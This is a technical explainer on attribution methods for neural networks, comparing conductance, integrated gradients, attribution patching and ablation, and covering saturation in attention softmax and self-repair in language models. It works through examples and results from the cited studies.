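Suppose the output is h₁h₂, where h₁ = x and h₂ = x², and the input x goes from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to each unit is the value of the other. Conductance multiplies this gradient by the unit's rate of change and integrates over x, which gives ∫₀¹ x² · 1 dx = 1/3 for h₁ and ∫₀¹ x · 2x dx = 2/3 for h₂. On the straight line in activation space, both units equal α at every step, so each gets ∫₀¹ α dα = 1/2. At the endpoint, both gradients and both activations are 1, so gradient times activation is 1 for each unit. Setting either unit to zero makes the output zero, so the effect of removing each unit is also 1.

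| Score | h₁ | h₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Effect of setting one unit to zero | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Internal influence | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Straight line in activation space | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

All of these numbers are calculated correctly. Both effects are 1 because the output requires both units. Gradient times activation matches these effects exactly because the metric is linear in each unit when the other is fixed. Internal influence is the average slope along the input path, and these slopes need not add up to the output.

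The two complete methods disagree because their paths raise the units in a different order. Along the input path, h₁ has made half its total increase at x = 0.5, but h₂ has made only a quarter. Much of the increase in h₁ therefore happens while h₂ is small, when it adds little to the output. Most of the increase in h₂ happens when h₁ is already large, so h₂ receives more credit. Along the path in activation space, the two units rise together and receive equal credit.

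If h₂ were x⁹⁹ instead, conductance would give 1/100 and 99/100, even though the endpoints, the upper part of the network and the effect of every ablation would not change. Conductance therefore describes the lower layers as well as the upper ones, which is appropriate for tracing how credit flows from the input but a drawback for studying only how the upper layers use the activations they receive. The straight line has a different weakness, since it passes through (0.5, 0.5), a combination that no input to this network produces. Conductance uses only activations that the network computes for some input, though those inputs can be strange, such as dimmed photographs or vectors halfway between a word embedding and a blank baseline.

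A hidden unit's activation can also rise and then return to its starting value along the input path. Let h₁ = x, h₂ = x(1 − x) and m = h₁(1 + h₂), with x going from 0 to 1. The metric m rises from 0 to 1, and h₂ is zero at both ends, so patching h₂ between the two runs changes nothing. Yet its conductance is ∫₀¹ x(1 − 2x) dx = −1/6, and that of h₁ is 7/6. The score for h₂ is negative because h₂ rose while h₁ was small and fell while h₁ was large, so its fall lowered the metric more than its rise had increased it. This score is misleading as a prediction of the patching effect. Integrating along the straight line in activation space instead gives 1 for h₁ and 0 for h₂.

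### Does completeness matter?

Dhamdhere and colleagues object to internal influence because it can have the wrong sign. If a hidden unit computes −x and the output copies it, moving x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1. Conductance gives the unit −1, but internal influence gives +1. Leino and colleagues reply that they measure sensitivity, not attribution, and see no reason why sensitivities should add up. As a slope, +1 is correct because raising the unit raises the output.

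Leino and colleagues also derive their measure from axioms, and the two sets of axioms conflict even for a linear model. Theirs require the score to equal the coefficient, whereas completeness requires it to equal the coefficient times the change. In the investment example, the first score is 1.05 and the second is $105,000. They also point out that game theory has two standard indices of voting power, only one of which is complete, and that which one is suitable depends on the statistical dependence between the voters.

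The reply is sound for questions about sensitivity, but internal influence then depends, like saliency, on the arbitrary scaling of the weights, which makes it a poor way to rank units by contribution.

### Choosing a reference

Complete scores explain the difference between the model's output at the input and at the reference, so changing the reference changes what they explain. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that has an output near zero and carries no signal of its own. The first condition isn't enough, because a slightly altered picture of a microscope can also have an output of zero for "elephant", and the scores would then reflect the microscope. For text, they defend using the all-zero embedding, which is not a valid input, by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. Lu and colleagues instead use the embedding of the mask token, which stands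 for a hidden word.

If the reference image is black, black pixels get a score of zero because they don't change along the path, even if the model uses them to recognise a blackbird. One remedy is to average over many references. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) lists this among several variants that preserve completeness, along with paths that gradually sharpen a blurred image or avoid steep gradients.

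Another remedy is to choose a reference that differs from the input only in the features that cause the prediction. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which deals with medical models, proves that if such a reference also has a neutral prediction, all the credit falls on those features. The proof is simple because the other features are the same in the reference and the input, so they get no credit. Such a reference is hard to find. Activation patching relies on the same idea when it pairs two prompts that differ in one name, although changing one name can alter thousands of activations at a hidden layer.

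Integrating gradients along a path doesn't necessarily remove noise. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) describes gradient times activation as prone to noisy fluctuations because it uses a single point. But *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) warns that a single path can accumulate noise from volatile gradients.

### What the uniqueness results establish

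Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods, which integrate gradients along a path from the reference to the input, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They took this claim from a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about dividing the cost of a joint project among its participants. They also claimed that, of these methods, only the one that uses a straight line preserves symmetry.

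*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that Friedman's theorem doesn't carry over to neural networks. In Friedman's setting, extra demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. A network's metric can fall as an input rises, so attribution methods must allow negative scores, and this admits methods that the theorem excludes. For example, integrating along a path that doubles back satisfies all four axioms but can give a negative score to an input that only ever raises the metric. An average over paths that never double back can't do this.

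Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no feature may get a negative score if the metric never falls as features move from their reference values towards their actual ones. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy this together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over paths that never double back. The result extends to ReLU networks under a technical condition. They leave as an open conjecture whether the original four axioms allow anything besides averages of path methods, including paths that double back. At a hidden layer the new axiom is not obviously desirable, because it rules out conductance in cases like the −1/6 above. Lundstrom and colleagues cite conductance as a reason to keep paths that double back.

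The second claim is also weaker than it sounds. Symmetry only constrains features with equal values at both ends of the path, so the path can bend for all the others. Lundstrom and colleagues credit Lerma and Lucas with pointing out that other single paths meet every axiom. Averages of paths can meet them too, as Sundararajan and colleagues concede. One such average, the Shapley–Shubik method, switches features from reference to actual value one at a time and averages over every possible order. If the output is min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a reference of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is smaller all along the line, while Shapley–Shubik gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

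*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives the method from other sets of axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that agreement among such derivations strengthens the case for the straight-line path, but objects that each one fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that a set of axioms determines the formula once the path is chosen, and concludes that the remaining question is which path to use. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) drops the dummy axiom so that a feature the model never reads can get credit for influencing one that it does.

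For hidden layers, then, the theorems support multiplying gradients by small changes and adding up the products. They don't establish whether the scores should be 1/3 and 2/3 or 1/2 and 1/2, since the same calculation gives either pair depending on the path. Dhamdhere and colleagues don't claim that conductance is unique. They defend it as a natural use of the chain rule and support it with experiments.

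### Testing the scores against ablation

Those experiments gave a mixed result. Dhamdhere and colleagues used GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and took the ten filters with the highest conductance on each of 100 ImageNet images. They switched off each filter in turn and measured the drop in the top class's logit, then did the same for the other methods. The correlation between score and drop was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance, 0.487 for internal influence and 0.07 for the raw activation. On a smaller network that classified the sentiment of reviews, the correlations were 0.99, 0.88, −0.43 and 0.19, in the same order. Internal influence had a negative correlation there because it leaves out a multiplication by factors that were mostly negative in that network.

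Conductance did better in a second test. The researchers picked the filters with the highest average scores for a class and trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone. Across four sets of five classes, the accuracy was:

| Method | 5 filters | 10 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 87.8% |
| Gradient times activation | 56.9% | 76.0% | 84.4% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 72.5% |
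| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 60.5% |

With about 400 test images in all, the 12-point lead over gradient times activation at five filters is probably real, but the 3-point lead at 20 filters could be chance. The test measures how useful filters are to a new classifier rather than how much credit they deserve for a prediction. A filter can help the new classifier recognise meerkats even if the original network hardly uses it.

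Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute the first result to the design of the test. Switching off filters one at a time is much like computing a discrete gradient, so they regard the advantage of gradient times activation as an artefact. They are partly right, because gradient times activation estimates the effect of ablating a single filter, whereas conductance measures the filter's share of the total change in output. In the worked example, conductance would do worse on the same test even though it contains no error. But gradient times activation would have estimated the ablation effects poorly if the metric had been strongly curved. The correlation of 0.92 therefore shows that it was a good guide to single ablations in this network, at least among the filters it ranked highest.

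If testing filters one at a time caused the advantage, it should disappear when many units change together. Shrikumar and colleagues tested such changes on a classifier of handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of neurons in a layer that differed most from their reference values, and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the first convolutional layer, the mean error was 457.9 for conductance and 457.3 for gradient times the difference from the reference. In the second, it was 255.5 and 255.3. The advantage disappeared, as the explanation predicts, but conductance did no better than the other method. Completeness guarantees the correct total only for the whole layer, not for a tenth of its neurons.

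The errors may be nearly identical because of how ReLU networks scale. Without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number scales every activation and doesn't change which ReLUs are on. The gradient is then constant along a straight line from zero, so conductance, integrated gradients and gradient times activation all give the same scores. With small biases, the scores would still be close. Shrikumar and colleagues caution against expecting the same agreement elsewhere, because gradient times difference remains vulnerable to saturation. DeepLIFT, using a rule designed for cases that integrated gradients handles badly, reduced the error to 145.7 in the second layer.

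Lundstrom and colleagues offer some further support for conductance. When they removed units from a convolutional layer of ResNet-152 in descending order of average conductance, accuracy collapsed quickly. Removing them in the reverse order generally preserved accuracy better than removing them at random. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference. They compared conductance only with random removal, though, so the experiment doesn't show that integrating was worth the extra compute.

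### Comparing methods at the same layer

Many comparisons of integrated gradients with Grad-CAM change the layer as well as the method. Researchers usually compute integrated gradients at the pixels, which covers the whole network, and Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, which covers only the layers after it. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, separated the effect of the method from that of the layer by running every method at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer. They arranged four confidently classified images of different classes in a two-by-two grid and measured what fraction of a class's positive credit fell on the image of that class. Credit spread evenly over the grid would score 25%.

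At the pixel level, positive scores from integrated gradients were almost as likely to fall outside the correct image as inside it. At the final layer, integrated gradients and gradient times activation located the correct image about as well as Grad-CAM. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) found the same pattern across seven networks. The VGG results are more informative than the ResNet results, because for ResNets the agreement at the last layer follows from the algebra.

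Much of the remaining gap comes from fine-grained noise at the pixels. Blurring the pixel-level integrated gradients maps raised the rank correlation between their localisation scores and those of final-layer Grad-CAM from 0.34 to 0.80 on VGG11, and from 0.18 to 0.63 on ResNet-18.

Grad-CAM still differed from integrated gradients when both were applied at the same layer. In a second experiment, Rao and colleagues gave each image in the grid its own classification head, so that the other images could not affect that head's score, and placed two images of the same class in opposite corners. Integrated gradients and gradient times activation gave almost no credit to the disconnected images at any layer. Grad-CAM highlighted both images of the class because of its averaging. It also located images poorly at most earlier layers, while integrated gradients improved steadily with depth.

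## Why can a saturated unit receive no credit?

Saturation is the main reason to integrate gradients along a path, even though this takes many gradient computations. If the metric rises with an activation and then levels off, the gradient beyond that point is close to zero, even though removing the activation would undo the whole rise. Just above a threshold, where the slope is steep, the gradient instead overstates the activation's effect.

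### A clip and a threshold

Suppose a network doubles its input, y = 2x, and then clips the result at 1, z = min(y, 1). With an input of x = 1 and a reference of 0, the hidden unit y is 2 and the output z is 1. Small changes in y around 2 don't change z, so the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times activation. Yet setting y to 0 lowers z from 1 to 0, and no other unit could account for the output because y is the only unit in its layer.

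Both complete methods give y the correct credit of 1. As x goes from 0 to 1, the slope of z with respect to y is 1 until x reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards. Because y rises by 2 per unit of x, its conductance is ∫₀^0.5 1 · 2 dx = 1. On the straight line in activation space, y changes by 2 and the average slope is 1/2, so their product is also 1.

Now let y = x and the output be max(y − 1, 0), with y at 1.1. The output is 0.1 and the slope is 1, so gradient times activation is 1.1, eleven times the output. As in the earlier ReLU example, the calculation applies the final slope over the whole distance from zero, but here the slope is 0 until y reaches 1.

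| Score | min(y, 1) at y = 2 | max(y − 1, 0) at y = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 1.1 |
| Effect of setting y to zero | 1 | 0.1 |
| Conductance | 1 | 0.1 |
| Straight line in activation space | 1 | 0.1 |

Both examples are adapted from Dhamdhere and colleagues. They write max where the clip needs min, and in the threshold example they use a gradient of 1 at a point where the gradient is 0.

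The threshold also makes the score jump. At y = 0.9, gradient times activation is 0. Raising y to 1.1 increases the score by 1.1 but the output by only 0.1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes the same jump for a ReLU with a bias of −10. Just above the threshold, the input gets a score slightly over 10 and the bias gets −10. The two scores add up to the correct tiny output, but neither is informative by itself.

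Their method, DeepLIFT, avoids both errors because it divides the output's total change from the reference by the input's total change. For the clipped unit, the output changes by 1 while y changes by 2, so the ratio is 1/2 and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1. For the threshold, the ratio is 0.1/1.1 and the score is 0.1. One backward pass computes all the scores.

A single ReLU has no upper limit, but a ReLU network can still saturate. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals min(x, 1). This requires biases, because a ReLU network without them has a constant slope along any ray from the origin.

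In the first example, ablation reveals the saturation because only one unit feeds the clip. When either of two units is enough on its own, as in the earlier example of redundancy, the gradient and single ablation both give zero, while integration gives each unit 1/2. The gradient then correctly gives the effect of removing either unit alone, and is wrong only as a measure of each unit's share of the output.

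### Saturation in a trained network

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, looked for saturation in GoogLeNet. They took 30 random ImageNet pictures, multiplied the pixel values by a factor that rose from 0 to 1, and recorded the probability of the top class. The probability levelled off for every picture, in most cases at a factor of about 0.2. The logits levelled off too, so the final softmax was not the only cause. Hidden-layer activations also changed little over the later part of the range.

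The network recognised a reflex camera in one picture with a probability of 0.9938. The pixels with the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966, so the prediction did not depend on them.

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the gradients of important features flatten only after a network has learned those features well and classifies the picture by a wide margin. This would explain how a well-trained network can have flat gradients even though flat gradients hinder training. If they are right, gradients are least reliable for the features the network has learned best.

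### Saturated attention

The softmax function is nearly flat where one option has almost all the probability. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) show that the gradient of a class probability p includes a term equal to the gradient of that class's logit multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. Taking the gradient of the logit instead, as Grad-CAM does, avoids this factor at the output, but a transformer also has a softmax in every attention head, and changing the output metric doesn't remove those.

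An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for every token it can attend to. The scaled dot product of the query with a key is that token's attention score. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. If only one key varies, the weight on its token is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

where s is the token's score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other scores. This function is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends.

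Suppose that patching the key moves s from 6 to −2. The weight falls by about 0.88, from 0.998 to 0.119. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a fall of about 0.02, less than a fortieth of the real one. Adding the second-order term of the Taylor series raises the estimate only to 0.10. Using the slope at −2, which is 0.105, gives a much better estimate of 0.84. The gradient can also overestimate changes in an attention weight. At s = 0 the slope is 0.25, so the gradient predicts that raising s by 8 will add 2 to the weight, which can never exceed 1.

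The flat lower end also causes errors. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight w becomes large only once its score has risen by about log(1/w). For a weight of 0.001, a rise of 6.9 in the score brings the weight to about 0.5, but the gradient predicts an increase of only 0.007. A first-order estimate can therefore miss a token that the head barely attends to on the original prompt but would attend to after the patch.

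Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give the gradient for the general case, in which several tokens may share the attention. If wⱼ is the weight on token j and gⱼ is the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight, then

∂m/∂sⱼ = wⱼ Σₖ wₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where the sum runs over the other tokens. If one token has nearly all the weight, every product wⱼwₖ is tiny, and so is the gradient for every score, however much the metric depends on where the head attends. (The gradient can also vanish because the attended tokens carry the same information, so that gⱼ and gₖ are equal.) *Echo* (2026) derives the corresponding result for the query, whose gradient also shrinks towards zero as attention concentrates on one token.

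The gradient for the value vectors doesn't pass through the softmax. A head that attends almost entirely to one token passes nearly the full gradient to that token's value vector and almost none to the query and keys. Attribution patching can thus detect what the head copies but miss why it copies from that token. It can also miss an earlier component that affects the output only by changing a later head's query, as some heads do on the indirect-object task.

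Kramár and colleagues found such errors in Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. In one experiment, the original prompt named Barcelona and asked for its country, and the contrasting prompt named Beijing. They patched each head's queries, keys, values and outputs separately at every token position, ranked these components by their real effects, and compared this ranking with the one from attribution patching. Attribution patching ranked many components with large effects very low, especially queries and keys. Patching many of these underestimated components also changed an attention weight substantially, as one would expect if saturation were the cause.

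### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues' remedy is to compute the softmax exactly and approximate only what comes after it. For queries, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and store the queries of every head.
2. Run it on the original prompt, store the keys and attention weights, and use a backward pass to find the gradient of the metric with respect to each attention weight.
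3. Combine each stored query with the original keys and apply the softmax. The result is the exact set of weights w′ that the head would have after a patch to that query alone.
4. Subtract the original weights w, multiply each difference by the gradient for that weight, and add up the products.

The estimated change in the metric is therefore

(w′ − w) · ∂m/∂w

Keys need more computation because the current token and all later tokens use the same key. Patching it changes the attention weights at each of those positions, so the estimate sums over them. For a prompt of T tokens, recomputing every set of weights for every key takes on the order of T³ operations per head.

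A shortcut reduces this to T². Patching one key changes only one score in each softmax, so the weights on the other tokens keep their proportions. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the patch lowers the first token's score by 2. Its odds fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × e⁻² = 0.203, so its weight becomes 0.169. The other two weights keep their 3 to 1 ratio and add up to the remaining 0.831, so they become 0.623 and 0.208. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the shortcut cuts the work by a factor of about a thousand.

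In the earlier example, where s falls from 6 to −2, suppose the metric rises by 3 for each unit of weight that moves to this token from the others. Ordinary attribution patching estimates that the metric drops by 0.06, while the corrected version estimates a drop of 2.6.

Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. Attribution patching takes about four, so the total is below six however many heads the model has. In the Barcelona experiment, the correction removed many of the false negatives. This is stronger evidence that saturation caused them than the pattern of missed components, because the correction changes only how the method handles the softmax. However, the comparison used ranks, so it doesn't show how close the corrected scores came to the real effects.

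The principle is to begin the linear approximation after the nearest nonlinearity. Kramár and colleagues also apply this to neurons, scoring each neuron's activation after its nonlinear function instead of the sum that enters it. Real patching gives the same result at either point, but the estimate is better after the function because it has one fewer nonlinear step to approximate. They recommend the softmax correction for attention components and ordinary attribution patching for neurons when averaging over many prompts.

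### What the correction leaves out

The correction recomputes only one softmax. If a patched query changes the head's output enough to saturate a later head or MLP block, the gradient still doesn't capture that saturation or any other downstream curvature. Zhang and Wang try to capture this curvature with a second-order term. The correction also applies only to scores for the queries and keys themselves. An earlier head that acts through a saturated query still gets its score from the ordinary gradient, which has to pass through the flat softmax.

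Scoring connections instead of single components fills this gap, because the method can then recompute the softmax for each connection that enters a query or key. But this takes up to (T + 1)/2 times as many multiplications for those connections, or about 50 times as many for a prompt of 100 tokens. The nonlinearity in the MLP blocks can saturate in the same way. Kramár and colleagues propose a similar fix, which estimates the change in the sum entering a neuron and then applies the nonlinear function exactly. This adds no computation if each neuron is a separate component, but adds a lot if each component is a whole MLP block.

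Normalization is another source of error. Direct logit attribution treats the normalization's scaling factor as a constant. Kramár and colleagues analysed this approach in a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. Holding the length constant generally reduced the error when the original and patched vectors were more than 60 degrees apart, but usually increased it when they were close together. Patching a single head or neuron barely changes the residual stream's direction, so they expect a constant scaling factor to be unhelpful for those patches and more useful for patches to the whole stream.

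Positive and negative effects that nearly cancel need a separate fix, and even with it, Kramár and colleagues do not guarantee that the method finds every important component.

### The limits of integration

Integration also handles saturated attention in principle, since the average slope between −2 and 6, multiplied by the change in s, gives the exact change in weight. In practice, its accuracy depends on the number of steps. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, place the last step at the actual input when they score a language model's components. With this placement, if s rises evenly from −2 to 6 along the path, one step gives the plain gradient estimate of 0.02, five steps give 0.78 and ten give 0.83, compared with the true 0.88. A narrower transition needs more steps because evenly spaced points can miss it entirely, though the completeness check usually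 reveals this.

Adding more steps doesn't help if the reference is in the flat region. For the clipped unit, a reference of y = 0 gives a score of 1 and y = 0.4 gives 0.6, but y = 1.5 gives 0 because the output is the same at both ends. That zero is correct relative to 1.5, but it doesn't mean the unit is unimportant. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing the reference by asking what to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they averaged the scores over several shuffled copies of the sequence, or used the typical frequency of each letter as the reference. Choosing a reference for hidden activations is harder because, as Lucas and colleagues point out, it is unclear which values would represent the absence of a feature.

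Integration can also add noise to the scores from the flat part of the path. Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, which is near zero where the metric is flat, so individual scores there can still be large if the positive and negative ones cancel. Miglani and colleagues measured this on 2,500 ImageNet pictures with pixel-level integrated gradients. They split each path where the logit had made 90% of its total rise and scored the two parts separately.

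| Network | Length of rising part | Size of flat-part scores relative to rising-part scores | Faithfulness, rising part | Faithfulness, full path | Faithfulness, flat part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% of path | 2.5 | 0.284 | 0.249 | 0.157 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% of path | 1.8 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.088 |
| VGG-19 | 49% of path | 1.7 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.081 |

The flat part accounts for only a tenth of the rise in the logit but has the larger scores (by Euclidean norm) in all three networks. Its individual gradients are smaller, but it is longer. The full scores are also more similar to the flat part's scores than to the rising part's. For Inception-v3, their cosine similarity is 0.88 with the flat part's scores and 0.63 with the rising part's.

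Two pixels can have real and opposite effects, so large scores that cancel are not necessarily noise. This makes the faithfulness test the more important evidence. Miglani and colleagues removed pixels in descending order of score, then in ascending order, and measured the area between the two output curves, where a larger area is better. Scores from the rising part alone beat those from the full path by 11% to 17%. They also changed less when the researchers added small random perturbations to the picture. Scores from the flat part still ranked pixels better than chance.

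Miglani and colleagues propose Split IG, which keeps only the rising part of the path. Its scores add up to 90% of the change in the metric. Using the class probability as the metric can have a similar effect, because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks the gradients once the model is nearly certain. But if the probability settles at a lower value, this metric can amplify the flat part. The same cancellation can occur at a hidden layer, but Miglani and colleagues tested only pixels, so their results don't show how large it is there.

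Other methods change the path to avoid flat regions. *IG2* (2024) describes Guided IG, which chooses its path based on the size of the gradients, and proposes a method that follows gradients towards a counterfactual reference. These paths may collect less noise, but changing the path also changes how credit is divided, so a change in the scores does not by itself show that the noise is gone.

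## What happens when other parts of the network compensate or cancel?

A saturated unit can get a gradient of zero even when it contributes to the output. Ablating the unit usually reveals this mistake, but not if another part of the network can produce the same output. The gradient score and the single-component intervention then both give zero, so researchers who compare them find no error. When a unit's effects along different paths mostly cancel, the intervention gives the right answer, but a small error in the gradient estimate can hide most of the remaining effect.

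### Two units that are each enough

In the earlier redundancy example, m = min(h₁ + h₂, 1), both activations are 1 and both references are 0. A unit scores 0 when removed from the input and 1 when inserted into the reference, and the gradients at those two points give the same scores. But removing both units lowers m from 1 to 0. Integrating the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input gives each unit 1/2, because m reaches 1 halfway along and the gradient for each unit then drops from 1 to 0.

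| Measurement | h₁ | h₂ | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate, slope at the input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removing from the input | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient estimate, slope at the reference | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Inserting into the reference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integration | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A second-order correction at the input doesn't help, because the metric is completely flat there and its second derivatives are zero as well.

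If credit means effect, 0 and 1 are both correct, because removing one unit leaves the output unchanged and adding one unit to the reference produces the full output. Getting 0 for both units doesn't mean that neither matters, since removing both destroys the output. If credit means share, each unit gets 0.5, because the shares must add up to 1 and the units are interchangeable. Switching a single unit fully on or off never changes the output by 0.5. That number is the average of what a unit adds when it is added first (1) and second (0).

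Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, argue that both units deserve credit, using an example from Judea Pearl's work on causality. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each soldier is fully responsible, even though removing one bullet would not have saved the prisoner. Taken literally, this gives each unit a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 and can't also be complete.

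Ablating heads in pairs would reveal this kind of redundancy, but the number of experiments grows quickly with the size of the group. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

### Backups that switch on

The two units above were active at the same time, but in a transformer, a later component can also start contributing only after an earlier one fails. Suppose the residual stream carries a signal u = 1, which head h₁ copies to the output. A later head writes whatever is missing, h₂ = u − h₁, and the metric is h₁ + h₂. Normally h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. If we set h₁ to zero, h₂ rises to 1 and the metric stays at 1.

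The gradient of the output with respect to h₁ is 1 along the direct path and −1 through h₂, so the total is 0. Everything in this example is linear, so the gradient gives the exact effect of ablating h₁. Integrating the gradient as h₁ rises from 0 to 1 also gives 0. Ablating h₁ doesn't change the output, so a better approximation to the ablation can't recover h₁'s contribution. The contribution does show up in the direct effect, which is 1 because h₂ is held at its normal value of 0.

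Edin and colleagues would credit h₁ here but not h₂. They point out that even if Archduke Franz Ferdinand would have died of cancer years later had he survived the shooting in Sarajevo, we wouldn't say that cancer helped to kill him. Their attribution better explains what produced the output on the actual run. But someone who wants to delete a behaviour by removing h₁ needs the total effect, which is zero.

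### Self-repair in language models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for such compensation in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model from the same family as Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, let the later layers recompute, and measured the total effect.

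For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. This was unexpected, because ablating a layer should also damage the later layers that rely on it, making the total effect at least as large as the direct effect.

To find out why, they ablated one attention layer at a time and remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the late MLP layers had lowered the logit of the top answer on the normal run, and they lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating an attention layer that directly adds 1 to the logit lowers the logit by only about 0.3.

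Cancellation and backup have different implications for credit. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit and a later MLP block reacts by subtracting 0.7. The head's net contribution is 0.3, which is what ablation shows, and the direct effect of 1 overstates it. Suppose instead that a backup head would have supplied 0.7 in the first head's absence. Ablation again shows 0.3, but this understates the first head's contribution, because it supplied 1 on the normal run. The gap between direct and total effect is the same in both cases, so a researcher can't tell from the gap alone which number to trust.

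McGrath and colleagues found that compensation shifts with depth from attention layers to MLP layers. The size of the direct effect best predicted the size of the compensation at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance and almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers. The small ablation effects there are therefore mostly accurate measures of net contribution.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. For the smaller models they used a million tokens from The Pile, a large collection of training text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

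self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit, and removing that contribution lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each had its largest direct effect.

The amount of compensation varied a lot from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so that removing the head improved the prediction. For one head in Pythia-410M that often had a large direct effect, the direct effect had no clear relation to the result of ablation. Dividing ablation effects by a constant such as 0.3 would therefore not recover the direct effects.

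Part of the repair comes from a few neurons that normally counteract the head and stop when it is removed. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the final MLP layer in Llama-7B. In over 40% of cases, a single neuron out of the layer's 11,008 made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. Which neurons compensate depends on the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly in both directions, so the few large changes are not the whole mechanism.

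### Why would a model repair itself?

Nobody removes a trained model's heads in normal use, so it is unclear how backups help the model. Wang and colleagues, who first saw the effect on the indirect-object task, suspected that it came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. But McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary.

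Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that many layers do the same job, each reducing the error left by earlier layers. In their account, the first head that detects an unfinished task does it and marks it as done. If that head is missing, the task stays unmarked and a later head does it. On the indirect-object task, the backup heads do start copying names when they receive the stream that the usual name-copying heads read. Rushing and Nanda also found heads whose direct effect shrinks when they receive their own output as an extra input, as expected if that output marks the task as done. But some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

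### Repair by normalisation

Self-repair also occurs for heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where attention and MLP blocks run in parallel and only the final normalisation follows. Rushing and Nanda trace it to the rescaling that also causes errors in direct logit attribution. If removing a head shrinks the stream, the normalisation amplifies everything that remains. In the earlier example, where the other components supply 15 units of a logit and the scale shrinks by 2%, this amplification adds about 0.3 to the logit. If the removed head had a direct effect of 0.5, the logit falls by only about 0.2, which is less than half of that effect.

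The stream tends to shrink because the output of a head that strongly supports the right token usually points in the same direction as the outputs of other components that support it. Rushing and Nanda tested one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale fell in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, in 99% with mean ablation, and in all cases with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though that head had been supporting the token.

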